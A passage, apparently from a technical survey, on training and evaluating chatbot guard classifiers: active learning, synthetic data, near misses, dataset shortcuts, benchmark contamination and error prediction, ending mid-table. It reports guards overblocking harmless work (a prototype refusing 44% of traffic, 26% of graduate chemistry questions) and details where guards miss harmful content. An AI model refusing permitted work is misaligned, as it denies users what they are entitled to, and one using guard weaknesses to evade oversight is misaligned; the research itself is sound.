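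### Choosing which responses to label

Most randomly chosen responses teach a guard very little, because it already classifies them correctly. Active learning tries to spend people's time on more useful ones:

1. The developer trains a first version of the guard on a small labelled set, or prompts a general model to do the job.
2. This guard scores a large pool of unlabelled responses.
3. A selection rule picks the responses whose labels would probably help most.
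4. People label them, the developer retrains the guard, and the process starts again.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation system, which used active learning to capture rare events. According to a summary in *FLAME* (2025), the approach balances uncertainty against diversity and relies on redundancy to find rare cases.

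An uncertain response is one that scores near the threshold. If the developer picks responses only by uncertainty, people may have to label 200 near-copies of the same borderline answer, so the selection rule should also favour responses that differ from each other. Adding a random sample or a second selection method is useful because a guard can be confidently wrong. If the guard gives a new kind of harmful response a score of 0.01, the developer will never find it by uncertainty alone, but might find it with one of these other methods.

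Newer systems give language models more of this work. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey, covers methods in which a language model chooses the examples for labelling or writes new ones. Krause and Chang used one to find confusing ads, such as possible clickbait:

1. A language model labels a large number of ads from a written definition of clickbait.
2. The system clusters the ads labelled as clickbait and the ads labelled as harmless separately, and looks for places where the two sets of clusters overlap.
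3. In each overlap, it finds the closest pairs of ads with different labels and sends them to experts.
4. It splits the experts' labels at random into two sets, one for fine-tuning the model and one for evaluating it.

They repeated these steps five or six times, until the model stopped improving. The next table compares the results with those of the same models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The scores are kappas, which measure agreement between the model and the experts.

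| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | About 250 to 400 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Smaller model, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Larger model, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably with roughly 250 to 400 times fewer training labels. (The 10,000-fold reduction in the title is for bigger models that Google uses in production.) But experts supplied the new labels, and about 40% of the new examples were positive, compared with about 5% in the crowdsourced data. Without a test on randomly chosen ads labelled by experts, it is impossible to know how much of the gain came from active learning.

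The models also still agreed with the experts far less than the experts agreed with each other. The evaluation examples came from the same selection process, so they were unusually confusing. They are useful for comparing two models, but not for estimating how many ordinary ads or chatbot responses a guard would wrongly block.

Active learning can also fail to help. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, two well-known selection methods, Core-Set and BADGE, did worse than random selection on a pool that a language model had already filtered to concentrate relevant material. If the tax company has already used a filter to find suspicious responses, a complicated selection rule may not be worth the effort.

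Selecting which examples to emphasize in training can improve a guard slightly, even when all the labels already exist. Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained guard judge each WildGuardMix training example four times, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They added extra copies of the examples it got right two or three times and trained it again, which raised the overall score from 0.841 to 0.848.

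### Relabelling after a policy change

A label is correct only under a particular policy. If the tax company starts selling payroll software, payroll answers that people labelled out-of-domain become in-domain, and a guard trained on the old labels will keep blocking them. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of fine-tuned guards, which need new data and retraining whenever the policy or domain changes.

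If the company recorded a reason for each label, such as "out-of-domain: payroll", it may be able to relabel only the affected responses. If 400 of the 20,000 responses are affected, five people need about 17 hours instead of 833. If the dataset contains only "allow" and "block", someone has to search for the affected responses, and a search for the word "payroll" will miss an answer that only mentions wages.

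Earlier training can also reduce the number of new labels a guard needs. Inan and colleagues adapted Llama Guard to ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts with its own definition of harmful content. With 20% of the training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. Llama Guard's earlier training also concerned harm, however, so the saving might be smaller for a company that moves from tax to payroll.

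More labels under one policy may not help a guard apply a new one. Sreedhar and colleagues tested their guards on several policies absent from the training data, including a ban on tax advice. On prompts, the guard trained on 500 general safety examples scored 0.873 under this ban, and the guard trained on the full dataset scored 0.871. Adding 1,080 conversations from nine domains, with labels for whether each user message was on-topic, worked better and raised the average across all the new policies from 0.871 to 0.893.

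Another option is to give a language model relevant labelled examples each time it makes a decision. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves such examples for ads, and reports that the system can enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days. The company can avoid retraining this way, but it still has to correct the affected labels in its test set, because otherwise every correct verdict on payroll will be counted as a mistake.

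## Can machine-written examples replace human labels?

When the tax company starts selling payroll software, it can instruct a language model to write several thousand payroll answers and label them all as in-domain, instead of paying people for new labels. Training examples written by a language model are called synthetic data. Companies usually collect text first and label it afterwards, but with synthetic data the developer chooses the label first and asks for text that fits it. Each extra label then costs only the computing needed to write the example. However, the label is wrong whenever the model writes something other than what the developer asked for.

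### From written rules to training data

Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, the predecessor of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. It has one guard model for prompts and another for responses. The "constitution" is a set of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. For guards against chemical-weapons information, the team produced the training data in six steps:

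1. They wrote a list of harmful subjects, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and a list of harmless ones, such as school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training wrote prompts on each subject.
3. The same model wrote harmful and harmless responses to each prompt.
4. Another model removed any refusals. A refusal with the label "harmful" would teach the guard to block refusals.
5. The team translated, paraphrased and otherwise varied the examples without changing their meaning, so each new version could keep its label. This is called data augmentation.
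6. They added harmless prompts and responses from outside contractors.

Like the second version of Qwen3Guard, the response guard gives a score after every token, but its training needs only one label per response. The main part of its loss is

loss = −Σ ln *pₜ*,

where *pₜ* is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label of the whole response after reading *t* tokens. Training therefore teaches the guard to estimate early on whether a response will turn out to be harmful.

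The two guards and the chatbot's safety training together stopped over 95% of test attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. Guards trained on more synthetic data caught more of these attempts at the same false positive rate.

### Why the guard needs rules about harmless text

An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. With improved training and the same subject matter, the rate fell to about 1.7%. Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless subjects, but they also reset the thresholds and made the examples more varied, so this comparison doesn't show how much the list contributed.

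In a separate experiment, the team trained the chemical-weapons guards without the text generated from the harmless list, but kept the contractors' text. Including the generated text made the guards more than 40% better at stopping harmful requests. This is probably because guards trained without it gave high scores to some of the harmless prompts used to set the thresholds. The thresholds then had to be higher, so more harmful text got through.

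The finished guards rarely blocked ordinary conversations, but they often blocked advanced chemistry:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the guards |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without guards |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the chatbot refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% |
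| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test at graduate level | 26.05% |

Sharma and colleagues think the guards lacked the expertise to classify such technical questions. Their comparison of different-sized guards at equal robustness supports this, since larger guards generally blocked fewer of these questions. But robustness was only 20% in that comparison, so the trend may not hold for a guard strict enough to deploy. The rules may also be partly responsible. Their harmless chemistry subjects are mostly things like cooking, cleaning products, industrial processes and school lessons, so the generator may have written few harmless examples at graduate level.

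Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's newer system. This is far below 0.38%, though it counts all flags on live traffic rather than additional refusals in a sample. Chemists can learn little from either figure about how often their own questions would be flagged or refused, because those questions make up a tiny share of the traffic.

### Near misses

A developer could get harmless text much more easily by taking it at random from the internet. The trouble is that random text rarely comes near the boundary. Suppose the tax company wants a guard that blocks advice on hiding income, and considers training it on three kinds of response:

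| Response | Label | Mentions undeclared income? | Helps to hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheme for hiding income abroad | Block | Yes | Yes |
| A love poem | Allow | No | No |
| How to correct a return that left out some income | Allow | Yes | No |

If the training set contains only schemes and poems, the last two columns are identical. The guard can get every example right by reacting to the words "undeclared income". If it does, it will block the useful answer about correcting a return, however many poems the training set contains.

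Now suppose the company adds as many answers about corrections as there are schemes. A guard that relies on the words alone can at best give each of these responses a 50% chance of being bad, for a loss of 0.69 (−ln 0.5) each. To reduce the loss, it has to learn something else that separates them, ideally whether the response helps someone hide income. Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, like these answers about corrections, are called near misses.

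*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, applies this idea on a large scale. It presents two guard models that judge prompts only, and almost half of their training data consists of near misses:

| Kind of prompt | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Near misses | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 216,137 | 17.2% |
| Total | 1,259,451 | |

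Astroware's rules divide harmful and harmless subjects into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful one, a language model writes a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose, taken from a list of nine that includes legal, historical and journalistic interest. For instance, a request for help with arson and a question about fire investigation might both mention accelerants. A prompt, its counterpart and all their translations go into the same part of the data. Otherwise, the guard could do well on a test prompt because it had seen the other half of the pair in training.

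The smaller guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven public test sets, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards Astroware tested. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger guard, with 4 billion parameters, averaged about 92. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger guard's false positive rate as 3.5% in some places and 4.7% in others.

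These are the developer's own figures, and they don't show how much the near misses helped, because Astroware reports no guard trained without them. Four of the seven tests also come from datasets whose training halves supplied material for HaloGuard. Two of those four account for its biggest leads, with an F1 of 83.5 against 75.6 on ToxicChat and 95.9 against 88.9 on WildGuard's test. On OpenAI's test set, which isn't among the listed sources, the smaller guard led by 83.7 to 81.0. (Some of the competing guards may have had the same advantage, since WildGuard, for one, trained on its own dataset.)

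The best evidence on which harmless examples matter comes from Sharma and colleagues, who removed one kind at a time from the generated text. The three kinds were harmless chemistry, which is closest to the forbidden subject; harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, which these narrow guards are supposed to ignore; and everyday subjects such as gardening. Removing any of them made the guards worse, especially the response guard, and no single kind mattered most for both. The guards therefore needed both near misses and ordinary examples, since neither could fully replace the other.

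Near misses can also be too similar to forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues tried using a language model to generate attacks on the guard together with harmless examples, but many of the supposedly harmless ones resembled the forbidden subjects so closely that they added noise to the labels. They left this data out of the later guards. Astroware tries to avoid the problem by forbidding usable instructions in near misses and having a model check each example against the rules and rewrite any that break them. This check helps only if the checking model can judge the boundary between harmless and forbidden content more reliably than the model that wrote the example.

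### A guard trained before the chatbot has users

Synthetic data is especially useful before launch, when a company has no conversations to label. In their 2024 study of off-topic prompts, Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o invent descriptions of specialised chatbots and write on-topic and off-topic prompts for each. GPT-4o generated over 2 million pairs of descriptions and prompts, and the team used about 17,000 of them for training and validation.

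Training on examples written by GPT-4o led to a large improvement on synthetic tests. One small language model, which reads the description and the prompt together, had an AUC of 0.73 before training and 0.99 afterwards. On 29,635 pairs written by a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, its AUC was also 0.99, but its recall was 94% instead of 99%. The guard had therefore learned more than patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing, though it could still have relied on patterns found in both models' writing.

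Results on outside data were less clear. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, the same guard had an AUC of 0.80, while a second guard that embeds the chatbot description and the prompt separately reached 0.92. But the team had paired these prompts with random chatbot descriptions. A harmless question about cooking is off-topic for a chatbot about healthcare policy, so a perfect off-topic guard should flag both it and a harmful prompt. The test treated harmless prompts as ones the guards should let through, so it measured how well they detected harm, although they had been trained to detect off-topic prompts.

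Three other outside sets consisted mostly of harmful prompts, and the guards caught between 74% and 99% of them, but these results don't measure false positives. None of the outside tests used real users' questions to a specialised chatbot, so the study can't show how often the guards would refuse a legitimate one. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where the team worked, has used the off-topic guards internally since September 2024. Chua and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of real queries once a chatbot is live and retraining the guard on them.

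### Learning the generator's habits

A language model that writes training examples has habits of style, and some of them may go with the label. The guard can then use the habit as a shortcut. Suppose the model that writes the tax company's examples begins 80% of the bad responses with "Certainly" but only 10% of the good ones. The company's real chatbot begins 30% of all its responses that way, good or bad. A guard that blocks every response beginning with "Certainly" would get these results:

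| Test responses | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same generator | 80% | 10% |
| Responses from the real chatbot | 30% | 30% |

The guard does no better than chance on the real chatbot's responses. The synthetic test can't show this because the habit is as common in the test examples as in the training examples. A test ten times larger would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading 80%.

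Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, found evidence that classifiers do learn such features. They trained small language models to sort film reviews, news stories and emails, using only human-written text for some and machine-written text or a mixture of the two for others. They then gave each classifier 200 new machine-written texts and averaged the probability it assigned to the correct class.

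Classifiers trained on machine-written text tended to be more confident on these texts than classifiers trained only on human writing. A classifier's average confidence alone was enough to tell, with about 87% accuracy, whether it had trained on any machine-written text, compared with 50% for guessing. The result compares different classifiers on the same texts, so it doesn't show that any one classifier was more confident on machine-written text than on human writing.

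Both types of classifier usually classified the machine-written texts correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a model asked for a positive film review writes a clearly positive one, while people write mixed ones. A synthetic test may therefore be too easy even for a guard that has learned no shortcuts. If the tax company asks its generator for out-of-domain responses, it will probably get more love poems than good tax answers that drift into investment advice.

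In the same study, classifiers trained on machine-written text were about as accurate as the others on human-written test texts. The team had adjusted the generator's instructions to achieve this, so the result isn't guaranteed, but it shows that a classifier can learn the generator's habits and still be accurate. Mixing in human writing also seems to help. By testing classifiers on human-written text, the team could identify those trained only on machine-written text with 93% accuracy. That accuracy fell to 68% when most of the synthetic training sets also included human writing, which suggests that those classifiers treated human writing more as the ordinary ones did. None of these classifiers was a guard, and the tasks were simpler than judging a chatbot's responses.

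Shortcuts can also come from how a developer assembles the data. In an early version of HaloGuard, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts, so almost everything in a non-Latin script was harmful. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The team responded by translating both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair.

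This only partly solved the problem. In the multilingual results, the smaller guard wrongly flagged 16.2% of safe prompts in the European and Semitic language group, but 68.5% in the Indic group and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group. The last two figures probably describe only Hindi and Thai, because the overall average fits the language mix of a public test that includes no other languages from those groups. For English, the table gives 22.1%, while the text uses the 4.3% from the English tests. Astroware attributes the errors to limited coverage of these languages in the training data.

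Developers can make it harder for a guard to rely on writing habits by giving harmful and harmless examples the same ones. Sharma and colleagues had one model write both the harmful and the harmless responses, so the guard couldn't just learn to tell two writers apart. The contractors' text may have weakened this precaution, since all of it was harmless. Astroware gives its generator real prompts to imitate, so that synthetic prompts have realistic length and tone, and formats harmful and harmless examples the same way. These measures work best against habits the developer has already noticed.

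### What people still need to label

The tax company has to test its guard on labelled responses from its own chatbot to find the other habits. It also needs real responses to set the threshold, because the scores of synthetic ones may be unrealistically far apart. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds partly on real conversations from WildChat, even though a language model had written most of their training examples. A company can spend the money it saves on training labels on these two sets, which can be much smaller than HaloGuard's training data.

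People should also check a random sample of a few hundred synthetic examples for wrong labels. Having a second language model do all the checking is riskier, as Astroware found with translations into Amharic. Its checking model rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts for supposed changes in meaning, but manual review and a separate automatic check found the translations accurate. Without a review of the rejections, the guard would have lost nearly all its harmful examples in Amharic. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the team turned the checking model off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

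Disputed cases need human judgement too, because someone has to decide what the policy means. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's errors on English tests and concluded that the test label was wrong in 51.5% of them, and in 77% of those where the guard had supposedly missed a harmful prompt. One of these prompts was a request for a joke about men, which the test labelled harmful but Astroware's rules allow. After the team corrected these labels, the smaller guard's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

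Many of the corrections are probably reasonable, and a company should judge its guard by its own policy. But the team reviewed only cases where the guard's verdict differed from the test label. If a label was wrong and the guard made the same mistake, the case counted as a success. To avoid this bias, people would have to relabel a random sample of all the test prompts without seeing the guard's verdicts.

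## Why do guards score well on familiar datasets and worse on new ones?

A guard can also learn shortcuts from human-written text. Developers usually assemble training data from several datasets, each with its own format and style, and a guard can often predict an example's label by identifying which dataset it came from.

Suppose the tax company takes 1,000 harmful texts from a public collection and 1,000 harmless ones from its own email archive. Every email has a subject line, and none of the harmful texts do. A guard can classify every example correctly by allowing texts with a subject line and blocking the rest. The company tests the guard on a random fifth of the data, held back from training, and then on its chatbot's responses, which have no subject lines.

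| Texts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back fifth | 100% | 0% |
| Chatbot responses | 100% | 100% |

The random split doesn't expose the shortcut because the test texts come from the same two sources as the training texts. Cross-validation has the same weakness. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data at random into five parts and trains five guards, testing each on the part it didn't learn from. All five parts still contain both emails and texts from the public collection.

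### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test checks how well a guard works on a source it wasn't trained on. The developer trains the guard on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The test needs several sources for each class. The tax company's emails are its only source of harmless examples, so if it left them out, it would have none to train on.

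Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, ran this test on 18 public datasets for the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*. The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and no chatbot responses. Fomin merged two datasets that shared the same instructions, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones and six contain both. In the 11 datasets with only one kind of prompt, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label.

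The guards were linear probes on four language models. The table compares their AUC in five-fold cross-validation with their AUC on left-out datasets.

| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With an AUC of 0.912, the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one 8.8% of the time, which is 22 times as often as in cross-validation (0.4%).

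For the six datasets that have official test sets, Fomin also compared Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on each test set with and without the rest of that dataset in training.

| Dataset | Content | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to obtain a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Malicious and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Malicious and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
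| Enron | Company email, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Malicious and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Malicious and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron emails resemble those in the tax company's archive. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. Without Enron, much of the email in the training data came from two collections of mostly malicious messages, so the probe may have learned the opposite shortcut, that email is suspicious. Fomin didn't test this explanation.

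Results on the other 11 datasets varied just as much. The probe was right on 92% to 100% of prompts in the four other harmless datasets. It caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer therefore can't predict from the average how a guard will do on a new dataset.

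Single-class datasets make shortcuts easy, but they don't account for the whole gap. On five of the six mixed datasets, the gap still averaged 12.5 points. (Fomin excluded the sixth because 95% of its prompts are malicious.)

Some of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. The test combines scores from 17 probes into one ranking, and some probes may score every text higher than others do. The best threshold did range from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets. But a deployer faces this problem too, because it has to choose a threshold before seeing the new texts. Some probes also separated the classes poorly within a single dataset, with AUCs as low as 0.655.

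In other ways the test may be too easy. About 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, have exact copies in another dataset, so leaving out a dataset doesn't always remove its prompts from training. Training on similar datasets also raises accuracy on the one left out. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together with every other example in their category, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

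### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

Fomin tested how easily a classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, which a person can guess by looking at the texts that activate it. The classifier identified the correct dataset out of 18 with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A classifier using the original activations reached 89.1%.

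So the information needed for a shortcut is there, but this doesn't show that the guards use it. Fomin looked for that in the weights of a probe trained on the sparse features. If a feature is useful in general, it should keep most of its weight whichever dataset the developer leaves out. The study measures this as retention:

*rⱼ* = minᵢ (*wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *wⱼ*),

where *wⱼ* is the weight of feature *j* after training on all datasets, and *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset *i*. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets, 1.9 without Enron and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is the lowest ratio, 0.06 / 2.0, or 3%. A negative value means that the feature switches from indicating one class to indicating the other.

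Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it rises from 7 at 30% to 28 at 70%.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. A developer who only checked whether features separate the two classes would have taken these for good evidence. But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will also lose its weight when the dataset is left out.

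Deleting all 14 features from the probe lowered its average AUC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Other features seem to carry much of the same information, so the probe can make nearly the same decisions without these 14.

Fomin also tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how each changed accuracy on left-out datasets, which was 81.8% for Llama before any remedy.

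| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| The same, with the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
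| Balancing malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these brought accuracy close to the cross-validation estimate. Fomin didn't try every setting, though, so a better version of one of them might work.

The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection of malicious emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the 16 that identify the dataset must also help to detect attacks. A method that removes everything specific to a dataset will therefore remove some useful evidence too.

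### Shortcuts in guards that read responses

Guards can learn shortcuts from the way developers collect responses. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines one such shortcut, the wording of refusals. Developers often get training responses from models with safety training, so phrases that signal a refusal appear almost only in examples labelled harmless. These phrases are good evidence that a model refused, but the rest of the response may still be harmful.

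Guards can also use the prompt as a shortcut. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 harmless responses with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one, and asked several guards to judge only the response. Switching to the harmful prompt raised the share of responses called unsafe by 13 percentage points for Llama Guard 4, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. Two guards that use separate templates for prompts and responses changed hardly any of their verdicts. The test is fair only if the responses were harmless after both prompts, since a response can be fine after one prompt and bad after another, as the "Once a year" example shows.

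A guard with this shortcut will block many good responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven open models. At least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Guards trained on these labels reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.885 when they could read the response, and at most 0.51 when they could read only the prompt.

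Existing guards, trained to classify prompts or to apply other definitions of harm, had a precision of at most 50% on the same data. A guard trained under a different definition scores lower even if it has learned no shortcuts, as the strict and loose modes of Qwen3Guard show. Harmful responses were also rare, which lowers precision even for a good guard.

### Test questions in the training data

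A guard can also score well because its training data contained the test examples, a problem called benchmark contamination. It may then have memorised the correct verdicts. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a guard for Polish text, reports an audit of the guard's training set. The set contained 899 of the 900 examples in one public test and 765 of the 900 in a harder version of it, so the developers discarded both tests. It also contained 149 of the 1,000 examples in a third test, so they used only the other 851.

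The team had added the two tests to its training data because they were carefully labelled, and noticed the problem only when it compared the texts directly. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that ordinary measurements don't reveal contamination, because the training loss falls and the test score rises just as they would if the model had really improved. A search for exact matches, like the one for Baszta, can also miss translated or reworded copies.

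Contamination, where test examples leak into training data, can make comparisons between guards misleading. *GuardNet* (2026), a study of prompts, reports that a widely used detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlaps with public data. GuardNet's own detector had near-perfect results when some test examples had leaked, but its AUC was 0.747 on 200 prompts that none of the classifiers had seen.

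### Unseen or just harder?

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that a leading guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 points, much too small to explain the fall. The new set's smaller share of harmless prompts doesn't explain it either, because the published figures imply that the guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts.

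Contamination could explain the lower scores on new prompts, but so could the prompts' difficulty. They came from the study, which looked for weaknesses in guards, and every guard in the comparison did worse on them. Young accepts that the result can't prove contamination. Difficulty and exposure tend to be linked even within one test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate.

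Researchers can separate the two by keeping the test questions the same and changing only whether the model has trained on them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A version trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six tests averaged 10.8 points higher on those tests than a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Both versions answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference. These were tests of reasoning, so the effect on a guard might be larger or smaller.

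For a guard, a full design would compare both versions on both sets of prompts. Suppose it gave these results:

| Guard | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the public prompts | 90% | 40% |
| Trained without them | 75% | 40% |

The first guard's accuracy falls by 50 points between the two sets. Training on the public prompts raised its score on them by 15 points, which accounts for that much of the fall. The other 35 come from differences between the sets, such as difficulty or style.

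A company that buys a finished guard can't retrain it, but test writers can make contamination easier to detect. They can divide their prompts at random into two halves, publish one and keep the other private. The halves should be about equally difficult, so a later guard that does clearly better on the published half has probably trained on it.

The private half won't expose every problem, because it shares the authors' style and format with the other half. If a guard has learned to recognise these, its scores on both halves will be too high. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) likewise warns that a private test set prevents only one cause of inflated scores.

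A leave-one-dataset-out test can detect reliance on the style of a source. In Fomin's study, accuracy on Jayavibhav was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it didn't. The drop can't be explained by Jayavibhav being harder than other datasets, because both figures are for Jayavibhav prompts, though not the same sample. But leaving out a dataset also removes legitimate information about attacks. Mosscap was the only dataset devoted to obtaining passwords, so the probe may have done worse without it partly because it had never seen that kind of attack.

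### Which label explains the text better?

Lek and colleagues think the usual training method encourages shortcuts, because the loss depends only on the verdict. Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, calculates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe.

It uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides of them. To judge a response, it works as follows:

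1. The guard keeps the prompt visible, adds the label "unsafe" and hides about 15% of the tokens in the response.
2. The model calculates how probable the hidden tokens are, given the label and everything still visible.
3. The guard repeats the calculation with the label "safe".
4. It does this for three random selections of hidden tokens and averages the results, scaled up to the length of the response.

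The score is the difference between the two estimates:

*s* = ln *p*(response | prompt, unsafe) − ln *p*(response | prompt, safe).

If *s* is above 0, the guard labels the response unsafe. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−*s*) converts the score into the probability that the response is unsafe, so a score of 2 means 88%. To classify a prompt, the guard hides parts of the prompt instead. This guard resembles the one from Emde and colleagues, which compares the probability of a response under two models, but it uses one model for both estimates.

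Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from two datasets and tested it on six others, three of prompts and three of responses. It had the highest average F1, at 84.9, followed by WildGuard at 84.8 and Qwen3Guard at 82.8. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking texts from safe to unsafe. LLaDA-Guard's advantage was larger on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. It allowed 88% of these, compared with 80% for Qwen3Guard and 77% for WildGuard, although Llama Guard 3 allowed 95%.

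It also relied less on the prompt when judging responses. In the test with 250 harmless responses, switching to a harmful prompt raised its share of unsafe verdicts by 6 points, much less than for Qwen3Guard or WildGuard.

To test whether the scoring method was responsible, the team asked the same trained model for direct verdicts. Average F1 across five test sets was 4.1 points lower with this method, and about four-fifths of the difference came from the two test sets of responses. But the model was trained to reconstruct text, not to give verdicts, so the comparison favours reconstruction. A fairer test would train a second copy of the model to give verdicts on the same 40,000 examples.

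The method can't remove a shortcut that appears throughout the training data. If every harmless example is an email, the model will learn that subject lines are more probable under the label "safe", and a subject line will lower the score. The other words in the text may outweigh it, which is an improvement on a guard that uses only the subject line. Lek and colleagues didn't leave out each dataset in turn, so their results don't show how much the method would narrow the gap Fomin measured. The guard also needs six calculations per text, while an ordinary guard needs one.

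### Predicting when a guard is wrong

Another approach leaves the guard unchanged and trains a second model to predict its mistakes. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, developed this at Microsoft for companies that promise not to read their customers' messages and so can't label them to check how well a guard works. They ran three guards on 13 public datasets, mostly of prompts, and recorded whether each verdict was right. The second model learned from the texts, verdicts and results. They tested it on each dataset in turn, after training it on the others.

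The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether the guard's verdict was right, averaged over the left-out datasets. The first column shows the result of always trusting the guard, which equals the guard's own accuracy. GPT-5.4 received ten labelled examples in its instructions, and the table shows the best of three versions. Phi-4 is a smaller model that the team fine-tuned.

| Guard | Always trust it | GPT-5.4 | Phi-4 |
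|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% | 76% |

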